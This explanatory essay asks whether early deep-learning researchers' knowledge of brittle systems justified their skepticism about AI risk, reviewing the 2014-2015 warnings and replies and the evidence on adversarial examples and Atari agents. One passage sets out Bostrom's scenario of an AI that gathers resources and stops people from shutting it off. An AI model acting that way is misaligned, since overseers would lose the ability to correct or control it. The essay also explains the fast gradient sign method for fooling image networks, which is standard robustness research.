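# Did deep-learning researchers' knowledge of brittle systems justify skepticism about AI risk?

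## What did deep-learning researchers say about AI risk in 2014 and 2015?

In 2014 and 2015, several famous people who did not work in AI research warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity. Some leading AI researchers replied that the warnings were overblown. They and the journalists who interviewed them often explained that people who build AI systems know how limited those systems are. The dispute was about AI risk, which here means the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe for humanity, including through loss of human control. It took place mostly in magazines, on blogs and on question-and-answer sites, so much of what the researchers thought is recorded only in a sentence or two of someone else's article.

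Human-level AI is AI that can do nearly every intellectual task about as well as people, although definitions vary between surveys. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field. Neither existed in 2015. A timeline is a forecast of when one of them, or a lesser milestone, will arrive. A practitioner is someone who builds or trains AI systems, rather than studying or commenting on them from outside.

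### Deep learning by 2015

Most of the researchers at the centre of the dispute worked on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. A neural network is a program made of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strength of the connections, example by example, until the outputs are right. With older methods, human experts had to program abilities such as detecting lines and corners in a photograph, according to MIT Technology Review's *Teaching Machines to Understand Us* (August 2015). A deep-learning network learns these abilities from the data.

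Neural networks were decades old by then, but around 2010 researchers gained access to more data and to cheap, powerful video-game processors, as Khatchadourian (2015) reported in *The Doomsday Invention*, a long New Yorker article. There had been no profound theoretical breakthrough, yet the results surprised many people in the field. In the contest based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a program gets five guesses at what a picture shows and makes an error if all five are wrong. The best error rate fell from 25.8% in 2011 to 15.3% in 2012, the year deep learning took over the contest. By 2015 it was 3.6%, below the human error rate of 5.1%, according to *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence* (2016).

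Two other results mattered to the debate. In late 2014 Google announced a network that could caption a photograph it had not seen before ("Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top"). In 2013 DeepMind, a British company that Google soon bought, published a test of a system that learned seven Atari video games with no instruction except to raise its score. The system beat all earlier programs at six of the games and outplayed people at three. Yet DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, told an audience at the Royal Society in 2015 that it still failed hopelessly at long-range planning, deferring rewards and tasks that need knowledge of the world. Khatchadourian noted that a five-year-old might manage these.

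### The warnings

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine able to improve itself might quickly go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, which the statistician I. J. Good had called an "intelligence explosion". Such a machine could be dangerous without being hostile, because almost any goal, even winning a game, could give it reason to gather resources and prevent people from turning it off. Bostrom feared that people would build a superintelligence before they solved the "control problem" of making it do what they want. He rarely gave dates, and he thought progress might look slow and harmless until just before the dangerous stage.

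Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, promoted the book on Twitter and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". At a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 24 October 2014, he called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" (a threat to its survival), as Kedmey (2014) reported in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*. He was comparing AI to stories in which a man is sure that he can control the demon he summons. A longer transcript in *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, published by CSER, a Cambridge research centre on such threats, shows that Musk offered the ranking as a guess and was leaning towards some national or international regulation.

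In December 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race" (BBC, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*). AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) quotes him more fully. He began with existing AI, which he called primitive and very useful. He feared a later kind that could redesign itself at an ever faster rate while biological evolution held humans back.

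Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, joined them in late January 2015. When a Reddit user asked him how serious a threat superintelligence was, he wrote that he did not understand "why some people aren't concerned". Sherman (2015), in *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots*, reported the three warnings together and added that Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which funds research on the dangers of new technology.

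### The replies

Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, had taught AI at Stanford and founded Google's deep-learning project, Google Brain. In a February 2015 interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said that "for those of us shipping AI technology" there was no realistic path from current software to software that turns evil. When the reporter asked him to look forty years ahead, assuming computers kept improving, Ng answered that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms and ideas. As evidence, he said that a translation program needs much more text than a human translator. He said that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but that he did not know how to do anything productive about it now, and did not work on it for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars.

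Ng gave a more precise technical argument a year later in *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, an answer on Quora. He wrote that almost all the value of deep learning came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled. The supply of labelled data therefore limited deep learning. He and others hoped for a breakthrough in learning from unlabelled data, but he wrote that none of them could predict when it would come.

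Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, gave his general view in February 2014, before the warnings began. In *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun*, Piatetsky (2014) asked him how far AI would go. LeCun said intelligent machines were "a matter of time", but that AI researchers had a long history of underestimating the difficulty. He compared research to driving in thick fog on what feels like a highway but is really a parking lot with a brick wall at the end. He said every new method had brought a wave of optimism and then a backlash, and deep learning might do the same. He also doubted that progress would keep accelerating.

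In late January 2015, days after Gates's remark, the reporter Erik Sofge published interviews with researchers online in Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015). LeCun told him that people who thought superintelligence was inevitable were confusing intelligence with autonomy. He called Musk's comparison with nuclear weapons exaggerated and misinterpreted. Yoshua Bengio, another deep-learning pioneer and head of the machine-learning laboratory at the University of Montreal, said that researchers would be baffled if they could soon build a machine with the intelligence of a mouse, and that they were far even from that.

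Bengio gave his reasons at more length in January 2016, when Knight (2016), in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, asked about machines that improve themselves. Machine learning was a slow, painstaking business of taking in millions of examples, Bengio said, and the improvement it produced was "in very specialized ways". The machines were "still so stupid" that he used to think the field should call itself artificial stupidity. (He has since changed his mind about the pace. By April 2024 he thought that superhuman AI might come within two decades or even a few years, according to University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’* (2024).)

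Sofge also quoted Dileep George, co-founder of Vicarious, a startup backed by Musk that worked on software modelled on the human brain. George said superintelligence "isn't something that will be created suddenly or by accident". In the magazine's March 2015 print edition, he added that the field was a long way from building anything that should concern the public. The following January, George (2016) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Is Going to Make the World ‘Thrive’* that AI was many years and many "fundamental discoveries" away from being able to learn, imagine and reason like a human.

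For his November 2015 article, Khatchadourian also spoke to Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, and Oren Etzioni, the chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle. Feigenbaum said it was ridiculous to discuss such things so early because AI was "eons away". Etzioni had called the fear of intelligent machines a "Frankenstein complex", but he was more careful in conversation. He said that nobody responsible would expect anything like true AI within five or ten years, but that most computer scientists would see no reason why it should not happen within a million years. He thought the open question was the rate of progress, and he wanted evidence about it.

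Feigenbaum and Etzioni were not deep-learning researchers. Feigenbaum was known for expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists, and Etzioni for software that searches the web and extracts information from it. Their remarks are better evidence of opinion in AI at large than of what people learn from training neural networks.

### Who knows best

Ng, LeCun, Bengio and George had made statements about machines, and writers who quoted them also used those statements to argue about who deserved a hearing. Sofge went furthest. He said he had picked his interviewees for their work in machine learning and deep learning, and that if anyone knew whether it was time to panic, they did. He wrote that genuine AI researchers, who "grapple with making systems that work at all", did not worry about superintelligence creeping up on them, and he ended by asking why anyone should listen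 to Gates instead.

Other writers also questioned the expertise of people worried about AI, but more mildly. The Splinter reporter introduced Ng as a man who builds AI for a living, and Musk and Hawking as people "not intimately familiar" with the technology. The print article, Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, acknowledged that Musk and Hawking were great intellects but doubted that they had a solid understanding of AI research. In May 2015 the novelist and former Microsoft manager Ramez Naam wrote *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* for the economics blog Marginal Revolution. He said that, as far as he knew, none of the three famous people worried about AI was an AI researcher, and then quoted several people who were. In 2016 the subtitle of an article by Etzioni himself appealed to "the people who should really know". MIT Technology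 Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* quotes that subtitle and disputes it.

Most of the contempt came from the reporters, though the researchers supplied some of it. LeCun told Sofge that most people who asked whether a superintelligent machine might remove its own safeguards were not AI researchers, "or even computer scientists". Ng's "those of us shipping AI technology" and George's "as an AI researcher, I know" are claims to authority as well as descriptions. But the Splinter writer was the one who could "practically hear" Ng slapping his forehead at Musk and Hawking, and Ng doesn't judge either man in the remarks quoted.

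Reporters also stretched what researchers had said. Sofge wrote that AI researchers were not worried about superintelligence catching them unawares "now or in the future", although he also reported that Bengio had left the distant future open. The print article paraphrases LeCun as stressing that human-level AI is a difficult, "if not hopeless", goal. This fits badly with what LeCun had told Piatetsky a year before, that he believed people would eventually build machines to rival human intelligence.

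These articles quoted fewer experts than their number suggests. Naam took his LeCun quotation from Sofge and repeated one of Ng's remarks from the February interview. His passage from Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, had already appeared in Sherman's Fortune article. (In January, Littman had called enslavement by superintelligent machines "purely science fiction", as Polhemus (2015) noted in *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science*.) Khatchadourian repeated the Mars line in November and credited it only to "another leading researcher". Sherman's five reassuring sources included an economist and a professor of applied ethics. A reader who found the same view in five magazines had therefore not seen five independent samples of expert opinion, though this doesn't make the quotations wrong.

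### The argument in four steps

No researcher set the reasoning out formally, and few of them went through all of it. Assembled from the interviews, it runs as follows:

1. Current AI systems are narrow and brittle.
2. No visible path leads from these systems to human-level AI.
3. So human-level AI is far off.
4. So the risk is low, or is not worth work now.

The two adjectives in step 1 describe different defects. A narrow system does one kind of task. IBM's chess program defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov but, as Khatchadourian remarked, could not have beaten a three-year-old at tic-tac-toe. A brittle system tends to fail when its input or task differs slightly from what it was trained on. A program can be narrow and still do its one task very dependably. In these interviews the researchers talked mainly about narrowness, along with the need for labelled examples and the lack of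 common sense. They said little about systems that break when a familiar input changes slightly, though deep-learning researchers knew of such failures by 2015.

Step 2 moves from the systems to the ideas behind them, and researchers named several missing parts. Ng wanted new algorithms. Bengio named learning without labels and real understanding of language, and he expected that researchers would have to combine deep learning with older work on reasoning and logic. George thought common sense had to come before even a first level of true AI. The step also describes what experts could see. Ng said he did not see a path, and LeCun used the image of fog to warn how little anyone sees from inside a research programme.

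Step 3 of the argument is a forecast, and the researchers who seemed to agree on it meant different things by "far off". Feigenbaum meant eons, and Ng meant hundreds or thousands of years. LeCun said that any danger was at least a few decades away, in a half-joking Facebook post that Luke Muehlhauser, a writer on AI risk, copied to his website. Etzioni ruled out only the next five to ten years. Geoffrey Hinton, a central figure in the development of deep learning who was then at Google, told Bostrom in 2015 that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070". The longest of these timescales is at least a hundred times the shortest.

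### Timing, danger and priority

Step 4 contains an "or", and step 3 is itself a conclusion, so the argument has three possible conclusions: human-level AI will not come for a long while, a catastrophe is unlikely when it does come, and people should not spend effort on the problem now. Someone can hold any one of these without the others, and each would need different evidence to support it.

A claim about timing needs evidence on the rate of progress, how many ideas are missing, and how well experts have judged such things before. The weaknesses of existing systems are direct evidence about timing if they show how much remains to be done. Etzioni thought much of his disagreement with Bostrom was about time scales, and he accepted that the field would one day have to address the deeper questions.

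A late date for advanced AI does not show that the danger is low, since a machine that arrives in 2150 may be as hard to control as one that arrives in 2030. Hinton is the clearest example. He gave a later date than many, but when Khatchadourian asked whether people could control such an AI, he answered that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. To conclude that the danger is low, a person needs premises about how future systems will come to have goals and how carefully engineers will build them. Several researchers offered arguments of this kind, which did not depend on when AI would arrive or on the failures of the systems of 2015. In the post that Muehlhauser copied, LeCun argued that robots could take over only after a whole series of stupid engineering mistakes, as if someone had built a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no off switch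 and no brakes. Etzioni, in the passage that Marginal Revolution carried, objected that being smart would not give a computer goals or a will of its own. George discussed a robot that is asked to mop up a spill and goes on to dry out the oceans. He thought that a machine clever enough to find a way of doing that would almost certainly be clever enough to see why it should not. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research told Fortune that loss of control was not going to happen, because developers would be "very proactive".

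Whether AI risk deserves priority depends on how long the protective work would take, whether anyone can do useful work before the technology exists, and what else the same people could do with their time. In his Mars comparison, Ng granted that the problem might one day be real but denied that work on it today would achieve anything. He added in his Quora answer that fear of killer AI was already leading policy makers to misallocate resources to "a phantom", when job losses were the nearer problem. Still, in March 2016, as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, he said that he had no objection to committees that studied the question, so long as he did not have to sit on one. Jeff Hawkins, the founder of the machine-intelligence company Numenta, had a different reason for waiting. He told Sherman that if a threat did appear, people could easily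 change direction then.

Others accepted a long timeline without concluding that AI risk was a low priority. George's company contributed to the January 2015 open letter that called for research on keeping AI beneficial. Bengio had just called the machines stupid when Knight asked him whether it was still important to think about the eventual consequences. He said "Absolutely", although he worried more about misuse and lost jobs than about computers taking over the world.

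## How did the AI systems of that time fail?

The argument's first step is the claim that the AI systems of 2014 and 2015 were narrow and brittle. Researchers have tested this claim directly in many experiments and found four kinds of failure. Networks gave wrong answers to inputs altered to fool them. They performed worse in conditions that differed from their training. They needed far more examples than a person does, and learning one task hardly helped them with another.

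Some of these experiments came out before the interviews of early 2015. Others came out years later, so the people interviewed could not have relied on them.

### Inputs altered to fool a network

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make it assign a wrong label they had chosen in advance. They succeeded with every network and every picture they tried, and people could hardly see the changes. AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, labelled a random selection of the altered pictures as ostriches. Szegedy and colleagues called such pictures adversarial examples, a term for inputs altered slightly and on purpose so that a model gets them wrong, though a person sees no relevant difference.

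Ordinary damage to a picture reduces a network's accuracy much less than adversarial changes do. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a network was still right about half the time when random noise was so heavy that people could hardly read the digits. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

Networks trained on different images shared many blind spots, so the weakness was not a quirk of one badly trained network. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into halves and trained networks of the same design on each half. They then made adversarial examples for one network, enlarged the changes somewhat, and tested the other network on them. It got 43% wrong, compared with only 2.7% for images altered by random noise of the same size.

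A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simple explanation. Consider a unit that multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Now change every input by a tiny amount ε, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative. Each change pushes the score up. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the total effect is

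shift in score = ε · m · n

Each input changes by at most ε, whatever the picture's size, but the total effect on the score grows with the number of inputs.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values for each pixel, has 150,528 inputs. When Goodfellow and colleagues fooled GoogLeNet, an image network built at Google, they set ε, the size of the change to each input, to 0.007 because this was the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. If the average weight size is 0.01, the score shifts by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5, although the picture looks the same.

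Suppose the score is the log-odds of the correct label (the logarithm of the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong). An attacker who reverses the direction of the changes can push a score of 5 down to −5.5, which lowers the unit's confidence in the correct label from 99.3% to 0.4%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights have size 0.01 and a coin toss decides the direction of each change, the typical shift is ε · m · √n, or about 0.027, nearly 400 times smaller than the attacker's shift of 10.5. This is why a network can classify a noisy picture correctly and still misclassify one that has no visible flaws.

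A deep network is more complicated than one weighted sum. But Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that engineers deliberately build networks from parts that behave almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train. If that is the cause, an attacker does not need a long search. One calculation gives the direction in which to change each input:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here x is the original picture, x′ is the altered one, and J is the network's error, which training is meant to reduce. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the rate at which the error changes as each pixel value increases, and "sign" keeps only whether that rate is positive or negative. So each pixel value moves by ε in the direction that increases the error. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method.

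The method worked on very different models. With ε at 0.25 on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, people could still read the digits easily. One network, of a type that misclassified about 1% of ordinary digits, misclassified 89.4% of the altered ones, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the error rate was 87.15% with ε at 0.1. Combining twelve networks barely helped, since the group still misclassified 91.1% of altered digits.

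Goodfellow and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by including adversarial examples in the training. The error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network was still very confident in its remaining mistakes. They wrote that no one had yet made a network resistant without losing some accuracy on normal images. They compared the networks to a "Potemkin village", an impressive front with nothing behind it. But they saw knowledge of the flaw as an opportunity to fix it, and noted that deep networks, unlike simple linear models, can at least represent a solution.

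Later evidence has weakened their explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how networks behave between a normal picture and its altered version, and found more departures from linearity in that direction than in random ones, even though the attack still works. Theorists were still looking for the underlying cause in February 2026, when *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* came out.

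In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) created images through a process modelled on evolution, rather than starting from a real photograph. A program altered images at random and, for each label, kept the image to which the network gave that label most confidently. In fewer than 50 generations, it produced images that a digit-reading network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence but that looked to people like static or abstract patterns.

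AlexNet, which had learned from 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, was harder to fool. When the program altered pixels one by one, AlexNet's median confidence reached only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, though the images for 45 categories scored 99% or more. When the program evolved regular patterns, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for real photographs. Many of these patterns contained a telltale detail of the category, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that AlexNet had learned features that separate one category from another rather than what the whole object looks like.

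Retraining gave mixed results. After Nguyen and colleagues retrained AlexNet with an added category for fooling images, its median confidence on new fooling images was only 11.7%. Fifteen rounds of the same retraining did not help the digit network.

All these error rates come from images that someone optimized to fool a network, so they don't measure how often it would fail on ordinary photographs, which the networks of 2014 classified very well. The experiments do show that a network could match people on a standard test without having learned to see as people do.

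### How DeepMind's Atari player learned

DeepMind's Atari player failed in other ways because of how it learned. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), DeepMind's first paper on the system, described a deep network trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The reward was the game score, and the input was the raw picture on the screen. For each possible joystick move, the network estimated how many points would follow if the program made that move and then played as well as possible. The program usually chose the move with the highest estimate, but sometimes moved at random to discover something new.

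After a move, the program could compare its estimate with a better-informed figure:

target = points just scored + γ × highest estimate for the next screen

The discount γ is a number slightly below 1, so later points count for less. Training adjusted the network to bring its estimate closer to the target. Over many repetitions, the value of a reward spread backward from the move that earned it to the moves that led up to it. The program also stored its past moves and trained on random samples of them, so it used each experience several times.

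By February 2015 DeepMind had tested the system on 49 games, using the same network design and settings for all of them. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) notes that the system reached human level in 29 games, which DeepMind defined as at least 75% of a professional tester's score. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of researchers, reports that the system beat the testers at 47% of the games, a figure it gives as background to one of its questions.

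The average hides enormous differences between games. The table shows eight games, with scores that *Learning to Play in a Day* (2016) reproduced from DeepMind's results. The last column gives the system's lead over random play as a percentage of the human's lead.

| Game | Random play | Human tester | DeepMind's system | System's lead as % of human's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,298 | 42,684 | 2,539% |
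| Boxing | 0.1 | 4.3 | 71.8 | 1,707% |
| Atlantis | 12,850 | 29,028 | 85,641 | 450% |
| Assault | 222 | 1,496 | 3,359 | 246% |
| Alien | 228 | 6,875 | 3,069 | 43% |
| Bowling | 23.1 | 154.8 | 42.4 | 15% |
| Asteroids | 719 | 13,157 | 1,629 | 7% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | over 4,300 | 0 | 0% |

The largest percentages exaggerate the system's advantage over the human tester. In Video Pinball, the tester did hardly better than random play, so 2,539% corresponds to about two and a half times the tester's raw score. Still, the system was clearly superhuman at several games. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reported a later evaluation in which it scored 1,334.5% in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks.

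It scored no points in Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to climb ladders and avoid a skull to reach a key before any points appear, and a program that explores at random almost never gets that far. Every target in the formula above is then close to zero, so the network cannot learn that one move is better than another. In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, Hosu and Rebedea (2016) blamed this combination of rare rewards and weak exploration, which also made Private Eye very hard. They got better results by starting training from positions in the middle of games that people had played. By 2020 a successor had succeeded at 57 Atari games, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026).

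### Shifts between training and use

A network can also fail without anyone trying to fool it, because it meets conditions that were rare or absent in its training. In December 2014, Nguyen and colleagues still treated it as an open question how well networks perform on kinds of images unlike those they were trained and tested on. The clearest measurements came later, and several used Atari games.

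DeepMind usually tested its systems from near the normal start of each game. A network might do well on such a test by memorizing one long series of moves, as Lake and colleagues explained, so researchers also started games from positions that a human player had reached. In July 2015, *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reported how DeepMind's system performed from these positions. Its score at Boxing fell from 1,707% to 246%, which was still better than the human's. At Video Pinball it scored 20,228 points, slightly below the 20,452 for random play, according to the tables in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015). At Atlantis it did about as well as on the usual test.

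The games in these tests could also last thirty minutes instead of five, so the new starting positions may not explain the whole difference. But neither change would reduce a player that understood Video Pinball to the level of random play.

Later researchers changed the games themselves. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a rebuilt version of the maze game Amidar in which experimenters could alter any part of the situation. One small modification cut the reward of a network like DeepMind's by a factor of about ten. The experimenters had changed the situation in the game and not just the pixels that represented it, so this was not an adversarial example in the usual sense.

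Another test used the game Breakout. Agents (programs that act in an environment) had seemed to discover a clever strategy of digging a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball would bounce around behind them. *Toybox* (2019), which also used rebuilt games, describes agents that kept hitting the ball to the same places however the experimenters arranged the bricks. The apparent strategy may have been partly a fixed pattern of play that happened to suit the usual layout.

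The same weakness appeared in language systems. In early 2018, programs from Microsoft and Alibaba scored slightly higher than people on a widely used reading test. Stanford HAI's *Grading on a Curve?* (2020) reported that when Robin Jia and Percy Liang of Stanford added an irrelevant but confusing sentence to each passage, AI systems' scores dropped while people did just as well as before. The linguist Christopher Potts told Stanford HAI that such systems pick up accidental patterns in their training data, and that there is no guarantee real-world data will be of the same kind.

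### The need for huge amounts of data

Ng had argued that human-level AI would take new ideas, citing translation programs' need for text. Lake and colleagues, who worked in cognitive science and AI at New York University, MIT and Harvard, made a more precise comparison with people. MNIST contains 6,000 training images of each handwritten digit, and networks that learned from it made almost as few errors as people. But a person can learn to recognize an unfamiliar character from one example, and can also draw new versions of it and pick out its parts.

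Their main example was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DeepMind's system trained on 200 million frames of each game, or about 924 hours of play, while the professional tester had practised for about two hours. The system had almost 500 times as much experience, but it reached less than 10% of the human's score when it started from positions taken from human games.

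Better versions soon reached 83% and then 96%, but they also learned slowly. One scored below 3.5% after two hours of play, compared with about 1.5% for random play, and 46% after 231 hours. Two of the paper's authors also tried the game. After watching two minutes of expert play on YouTube and practising for 15 to 20 minutes, both had individual games above the professional's average of 4,335 points. The test was informal and both players had a stake in the result, but the difference in learning speed is so large that a fairer sample would hardly remove it.

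One reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because people come to Frostbite after years of dealing with objects, dangers and other games, while the network starts with nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, and said this was their point, since people never start from scratch and a machine that learned like a person would need some equivalent of that background. The results therefore show that the network lacked useful prior knowledge, but not that it would learn just as slowly if it had some.

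AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, also needed a lot of data. It had probably played about a hundred million games against itself, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Lee had probably played about 50,000 in his life.

### Learning one game and then another

DeepMind trained a separate network for each of 49 Atari games. The system looked general because one design could learn many games, but the network that had mastered Boxing had learned nothing about Breakout. In 2016, when other researchers let networks share what they had learned across games, Lake and colleagues described the benefits as modest.

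A network also could not take on a new goal within the game it had learned without new training. Lake and colleagues gave the examples of playing Frostbite for the lowest possible score or to beat a friend by only a little, which a person can try at once. They also wrote that merely changing the colour of objects would devastate the network's play, though they cited no experiment testing this.

In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) ran a similar experiment with Breakout. They trained an agent on the standard game, then tested it on altered versions without further training. The agent, A3C, was a 2016 DeepMind design that generally performed better than the 2015 system. The researchers compared A3C with their own program, the Schema Network, which learns cause-and-effect rules about the objects in a game and uses them to plan.

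| Change to Breakout | A3C's average score | Schema Network's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.55 | 35.22 |
| Target bricks that reappear elsewhere | 6.83 | 21.38 |
| Three balls to juggle and no bricks | −39.35 | −0.11 |

The Schema Network had scored 36.33 on the standard game, so raising the paddle did not lower its score. Kansky and colleagues concluded that A3C had never learned that its moves control the paddle and that the paddle controls the ball.

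This experiment is weaker evidence than it appears from the table. A3C trained on 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what DeepMind had given the 2015 system. Kansky and colleagues report no score for it on standard Breakout, so we can't calculate how much its performance fell when the game changed. Its results also varied greatly, and the 0.60 for the raised paddle has a spread of about 20 points on either side. The Schema Network received a description of the objects on the screen, not just pixels, although A3C still scored only 11.10 with the raised paddle when given similar information. Everyone on the team, including Dileep George, worked at Vicarious, which was pursuing an alternative to standard deep learning.

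A larger study has since dealt with most of these objections. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that had trained on 200 million frames, including a version of DeepMind's original design. The agents played 17 standard games and about thirty variations, most of which made the game easier. For example, in a game where a chicken has to cross a road, one variation kept the cars still. Every type of agent scored lower on the variations overall, though one, IMPALA, still performed above the level of expert human players on average.

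Blüml and colleagues also ran an online study with 128 people on 15 of the games, and the players' scores held up when the games changed. The researchers had chosen variations that gave most agents trouble, so the study exaggerates the typical gap between people and agents, but it confirms that the changes had not simply made the games harder.

In the table-tennis game Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, and agents had learned to work out where the ball was from the position of that paddle. When experimenters made the opponent stand still after hitting the ball, the agents played worse, although the change made the game no harder for a person. An agent could therefore win at standard Pong for years without anyone noticing that it relied on the opponent's paddle to locate the ball.

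### What researchers could know in early 2015

All three papers on fooling image networks were public before LeCun, Bengio and Ng gave their interviews in January and February 2015. The 2013 paper had co-authors at Bengio's university and at LeCun's company, and Goodfellow and colleagues thanked Hinton for helpful discussions. Leading deep-learning researchers could easily have known about this weakness, whether or not they mentioned it to reporters.

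Deep-learning researchers knew about the other main limits from ordinary work, because anyone who trained a network had to collect data for it and start again for a new task. DeepMind's first Atari paper had already appeared, but the full results for 49 games, including a score of zero on Montezuma's Revenge, came out only at the end of February 2015.

There was much less evidence on shifts between training and use. The scores from human starting positions date from July 2015, and tests with altered games first appeared two years later. A researcher in early 2015 could have expected such results from experience but could not have cited them, so they should not count as part of what the skeptics knew.

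Step 1 was already true when the skeptics relied on it, and later experiments on systems of the same kind confirmed it. By early 2015, researchers had shown that changes invisible to people could make the best image networks mislabel pictures. The leading game-playing system needed a separate network for each game, trained on weeks' worth of play. These systems were excellent at particular tasks under familiar conditions, as one would expect of narrow, brittle systems.

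## Why might brittle systems mean that human-level AI is far off?

Skeptics who inferred from the brittleness of 2015's AI systems that human-level AI was far off needed a reason to think the brittleness would last, but they often didn't give one. For example, in MIT Technology Review's *Progress in AI isn't as Impressive as You Might Think* (2017), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson said it was clear that human-level AI was a long way off, and pointed to systems that could not adapt when their task changed slightly. A careful researcher could have drawn a reason from the history of the field, from what the failures suggested was missing, or from estimates of how fast AI had progressed so far.

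### Two earlier waves of optimism

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new mathematical theorem. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared such predictions with results. The chess program that Simon wrote with two colleagues had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation and mainly learned how complicated language is.

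Dreyfus found the same pattern in most of the areas he examined. Programs quickly succeeded at simple tasks, or did complex ones poorly, and then hardly improved. He used chess to explain why. A program looks ahead by listing possible moves and the replies to each, and the number of possibilities multiplies with each turn. A good player first notices something promising, such as an undefended rook, and calculates only from there. The early programs did well at games, or parts of games, where listing possibilities was enough, so their success was no sign that they would soon manage the rest.

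Edward Feigenbaum called AI "eons away" in 2015, but he was more hopeful in the 1960s. He and a co-editor defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon. The climber gains height with every branch, but he will never reach the moon by climbing. If AI is like this, forecasters can't use even a long series of real improvements to estimate how much distance is left.

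AI researchers did not welcome the criticism. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Papert, a leading AI researcher at MIT, made fun of Dreyfus for arguing that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. But Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed old forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project and judged that Dreyfus had been largely right about the methods of the 1960s, for roughly the right reasons. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

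The second wave came in the 1980s with expert systems. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", described one of the best known, MYCIN, in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). MYCIN advised doctors on blood infections and meningitis, using a collection of rules that each triggered an action when the facts of a case fitted a pattern. On its own subject it scored better than practising physicians and about as well as specialists. But if a user entered cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of cholera long before that.

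McCarthy called such systems "brittle", meaning that they were hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually gave no warning when a case lay outside it. This is similar to the brittleness of neural networks, although the cause was different. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that the specialists who supplied the rules also relied unconsciously on common sense, so nobody had put it into the programs.

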